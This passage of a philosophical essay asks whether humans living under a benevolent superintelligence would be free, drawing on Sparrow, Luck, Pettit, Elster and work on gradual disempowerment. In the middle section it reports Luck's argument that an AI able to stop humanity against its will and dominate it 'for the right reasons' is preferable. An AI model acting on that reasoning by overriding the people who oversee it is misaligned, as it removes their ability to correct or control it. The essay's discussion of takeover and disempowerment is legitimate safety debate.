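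Another objection is that people could build an AI that would never want to act against them. Sparrow replies that such an AI would still be able to harm them if it did want to. To preserve human freedom, its design would have to make it unable to harm them, presumably by making it unable to want to. He doubts that people could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something with its desires fixed this way would be a genuine agent. Fixing its motives would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of what is good for people.

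This second answer is less convincing. Most people could not bring themselves to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. If an AI were certain never to want to harm anyone, people would have little to fear from it, and their remaining complaint would be about their status. In practice, nobody could be certain of this, so people would have a reason to please the AI, as dogs please their owners. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes how a slave who expects the master to step in if displeased does what the master wants without the master having to act.

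Sparrow's argument does not apply to an AI that people can really switch off. But an AI that obeys people gives power to whoever controls it, and a few humans could use that power to dominate the rest. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues that a system designed to comply even against its own judgement is more likely to help people who want to use it for harm.

### Luck's reply

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) argues that people can reject an option without asking about the odds if even its best outcome is bad. Most people board planes despite a small risk of a crash, but they would refuse if the best they could expect was a hijacking that ended safely after several traumatic days. People can reject superintelligence just as quickly if the best it offers is life as a pet and that life is bad.

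Luck restates Sparrow's argument in three premises:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If they should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

He then puts God in place of the AI, using the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such a God must also be perfectly good. Sparrow's reasons for the third premise seem to apply to God too. God's goodness gives people no control over what God does, and they could not overthrow God or meet God as an equal. Believers regard God as an agent even though God cannot want to do evil. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, so people who want God to exist must reject one of its premises.

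Some people would accept that conclusion. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God and did not want the universe to be like that. The comparison also makes AI look too good, because Swinburne's God cannot fail to be good, whereas an AI's motives would depend on how its makers trained it.

Luck himself rejects the first premise, at least as it stands. He imagines that humans, corrupted by the luxury AI has brought them, decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their way of life. If their AI cannot act against their interests, they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. If it can, it stops them. The second future is better, even though the AI dominates humanity. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while something can still stop them for the right reasons.

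Luck adds the example of parents, drawing on the philosopher Anca Gheaus. She argues that removing parents' power to interfere arbitrarily in their children's lives would also damage the care and intimacy that children need. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to claim that adults are like children.

Stopping an atrocity does not usually require domination. In Pettit's republic, the police can stop a murderer, and the citizens control the police. Luck's example is different because all of humanity has gone wrong at once, so any power that humans controlled would fail too. This is a reason to want an unchecked guardian. But people would have to live under the guardian's power all the time to be protected in a rare emergency, and nobody could stop the guardian if its judgement failed. Luck says he is not particularly confident that a superintelligence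 would be the right kind of guardian.

Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, reply that Luck's idea of being "rightly dominated" is highly problematic if people understand how the AI works, and even more so if they don't. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, helps explain why understanding matters. Legislatures give power to central banks and regulators but can monitor the results and take the power back. This works because both sides have roughly comparable minds. A superintelligence would understand people far better than they understood it, so people might be unable to judge its record or tell when it had interfered arbitrarily. Rost thinks better institutions might limit how far its authority spread, but he doesn't think they could prevent domination when the gap in ability is permanent. He says this problem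 calls for new political theory.

### If people came to like being kept

People might get used to a kind AI, or the AI might alter them so that they liked being kept. Liking it would not make them free on Pettit's account. Thomas Hobbes held that an obstacle takes away a person's freedom only if it blocks something the person wants to do. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison, an objection Pettit (2024) calls devastating in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*.

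People can also be dominated without knowing it. Pettit argues that someone who learns years later that another person had unchecked power over them was already unfree at the time. His critic Niko Kolodny thinks the more serious wrong is subordination, or standing beneath another person in a hierarchy. On his account, subordination exists only between natural persons, and only if they register the difference in power. Humans therefore could not be subordinate to an AI in his sense, though they could be subordinate to the people who controlled it.

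A person can be unfree and still live well, so it also matters whether contentment is good evidence of a good life. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wishes that people form by adjusting to what they can get. Jon Elster named his 1983 book on the subject *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because they had learned to expect less, not because they were healthier.

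A doctor could have examined the widows and found out. But a doctor might find nothing wrong with humans whom an AI had altered, because they could be healthy and long-lived as well as cheerful. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI as humanity's conservator, a guardian for adults who cannot manage their own affairs. He compares people who accepted this to the "happy slaves" whom defenders of American slavery described. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom cannot truly be happy. But Douglass's answer shows only that observers mistook misery for happiness, and an AI that could alter brains might produce real happiness.

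How much people's approval counts depends on how they came to give it. Elster distinguished unconscious adaptation from choosing to change one's own wishes, as someone might on entering a monastery. If people understood a change, could refuse it and later reverse it, their approval would be fairly good evidence that it had been good for them. If the AI changed them without asking, their approval would do almost nothing to justify the change, because the AI would have produced that approval.

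Their children are a harder case, because they might never have had any other wishes. Philosophers have discussed the reverse case, in which humans design AI servants. Steve Petersen argued in *Designing People to Serve* (2012) that it need not be wrong to build an artificial person who loves doing laundry, because such a person would be doing what it wanted, and nobody chooses the wishes they start life with. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in 2020 that an AI with the moral standing of a human should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those that suit its makers. They were especially worried about people building AIs that would cheerfully sacrifice themselves.

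Petersen is right about where wishes come from. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly note that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many past cultures. But parents and cultures shape wishes imprecisely, and children often reject what their parents want for them. Schwitzgebel and Garza's condition allows for such rejection. If humans could still get tired of being kept, the AI would learn something from hearing that they were happy. Otherwise, they would be like the hen whose keeper has designed her to want only what he means to provide.

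### Prosperous people without influence

Some writers on AI risk put comfortable captivity in the same category as extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts three outcomes as existential catastrophes: human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and the permanent loss of meaningful human influence over civilisation's future. In the third, people could still be numerous and prosperous. The classification follows the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who define an existential catastrophe as one that permanently destroys or drastically curtails humanity's potential. Captivity would fit that definition because kept humans could not decide to live differently, however long they lived well.

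This definition requires that people hand decisions to machines and permanently lose any realistic way of taking them back. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore separate how much influence people have at a given time from *Q*, the probability that they will avoid losing it for good. The chance of permanent loss is 1 − *Q*. A society might let AI make nearly all its decisions but keep a reliable way to replace the AI. If its *Q* were 0.95, its chance of permanent loss would be 5%. Another society might still make most decisions itself but depend on a system it could not replace. Its people would have more influence for the time being, but if its *Q* were 0.6, its chance of permanent loss would be 40%.

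Kulveit and colleagues explain how this could happen without an AI seizing power. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because those systems need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. About 60% of American national income goes to labour. If AI did the work, people could still live well on investments or government payments, but their share of economic decisions would shrink towards nothing. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment" and consider it an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall.

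They also think prosperity might not last. AI systems could outbid people for land and energy, and markets might stop supplying what humans need to live. People would then be like cattle on an industrial farm, dependent on systems they neither understand nor influence. So even someone who cares only about welfare has a reason to care whether people keep their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues are less certain that a loss of cultural influence would be bad. They compare it to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, who have little power in the states where they live but whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever. They write that a similar future for human culture is "not obviously bad in and of itself", though people would be less able to resist harmful trends.

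Critics disagree with different parts of this argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the scenarios themselves. It describes the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* as assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. Wozniak presumably would not call it a catastrophe if humans were kept well, and Luck would not if the AI were the right kind. Ross Quillian, a computer scientist whom Darrach interviewed in 1970, said that if he had to choose between people and machines, he would be loyal to "intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise". Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their classification depends partly on value judgements about which kinds of influence matter.

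Another objection is that most people have never had much influence over civilisation's future. A medieval serf had no more say in it than a kept human would. But lords needed the serfs' labour and eventually died, and over the centuries many serfs' descendants became citizens. A superintelligence might not need anyone's labour and might never die, so the descendants of kept humans might never get a similar chance.
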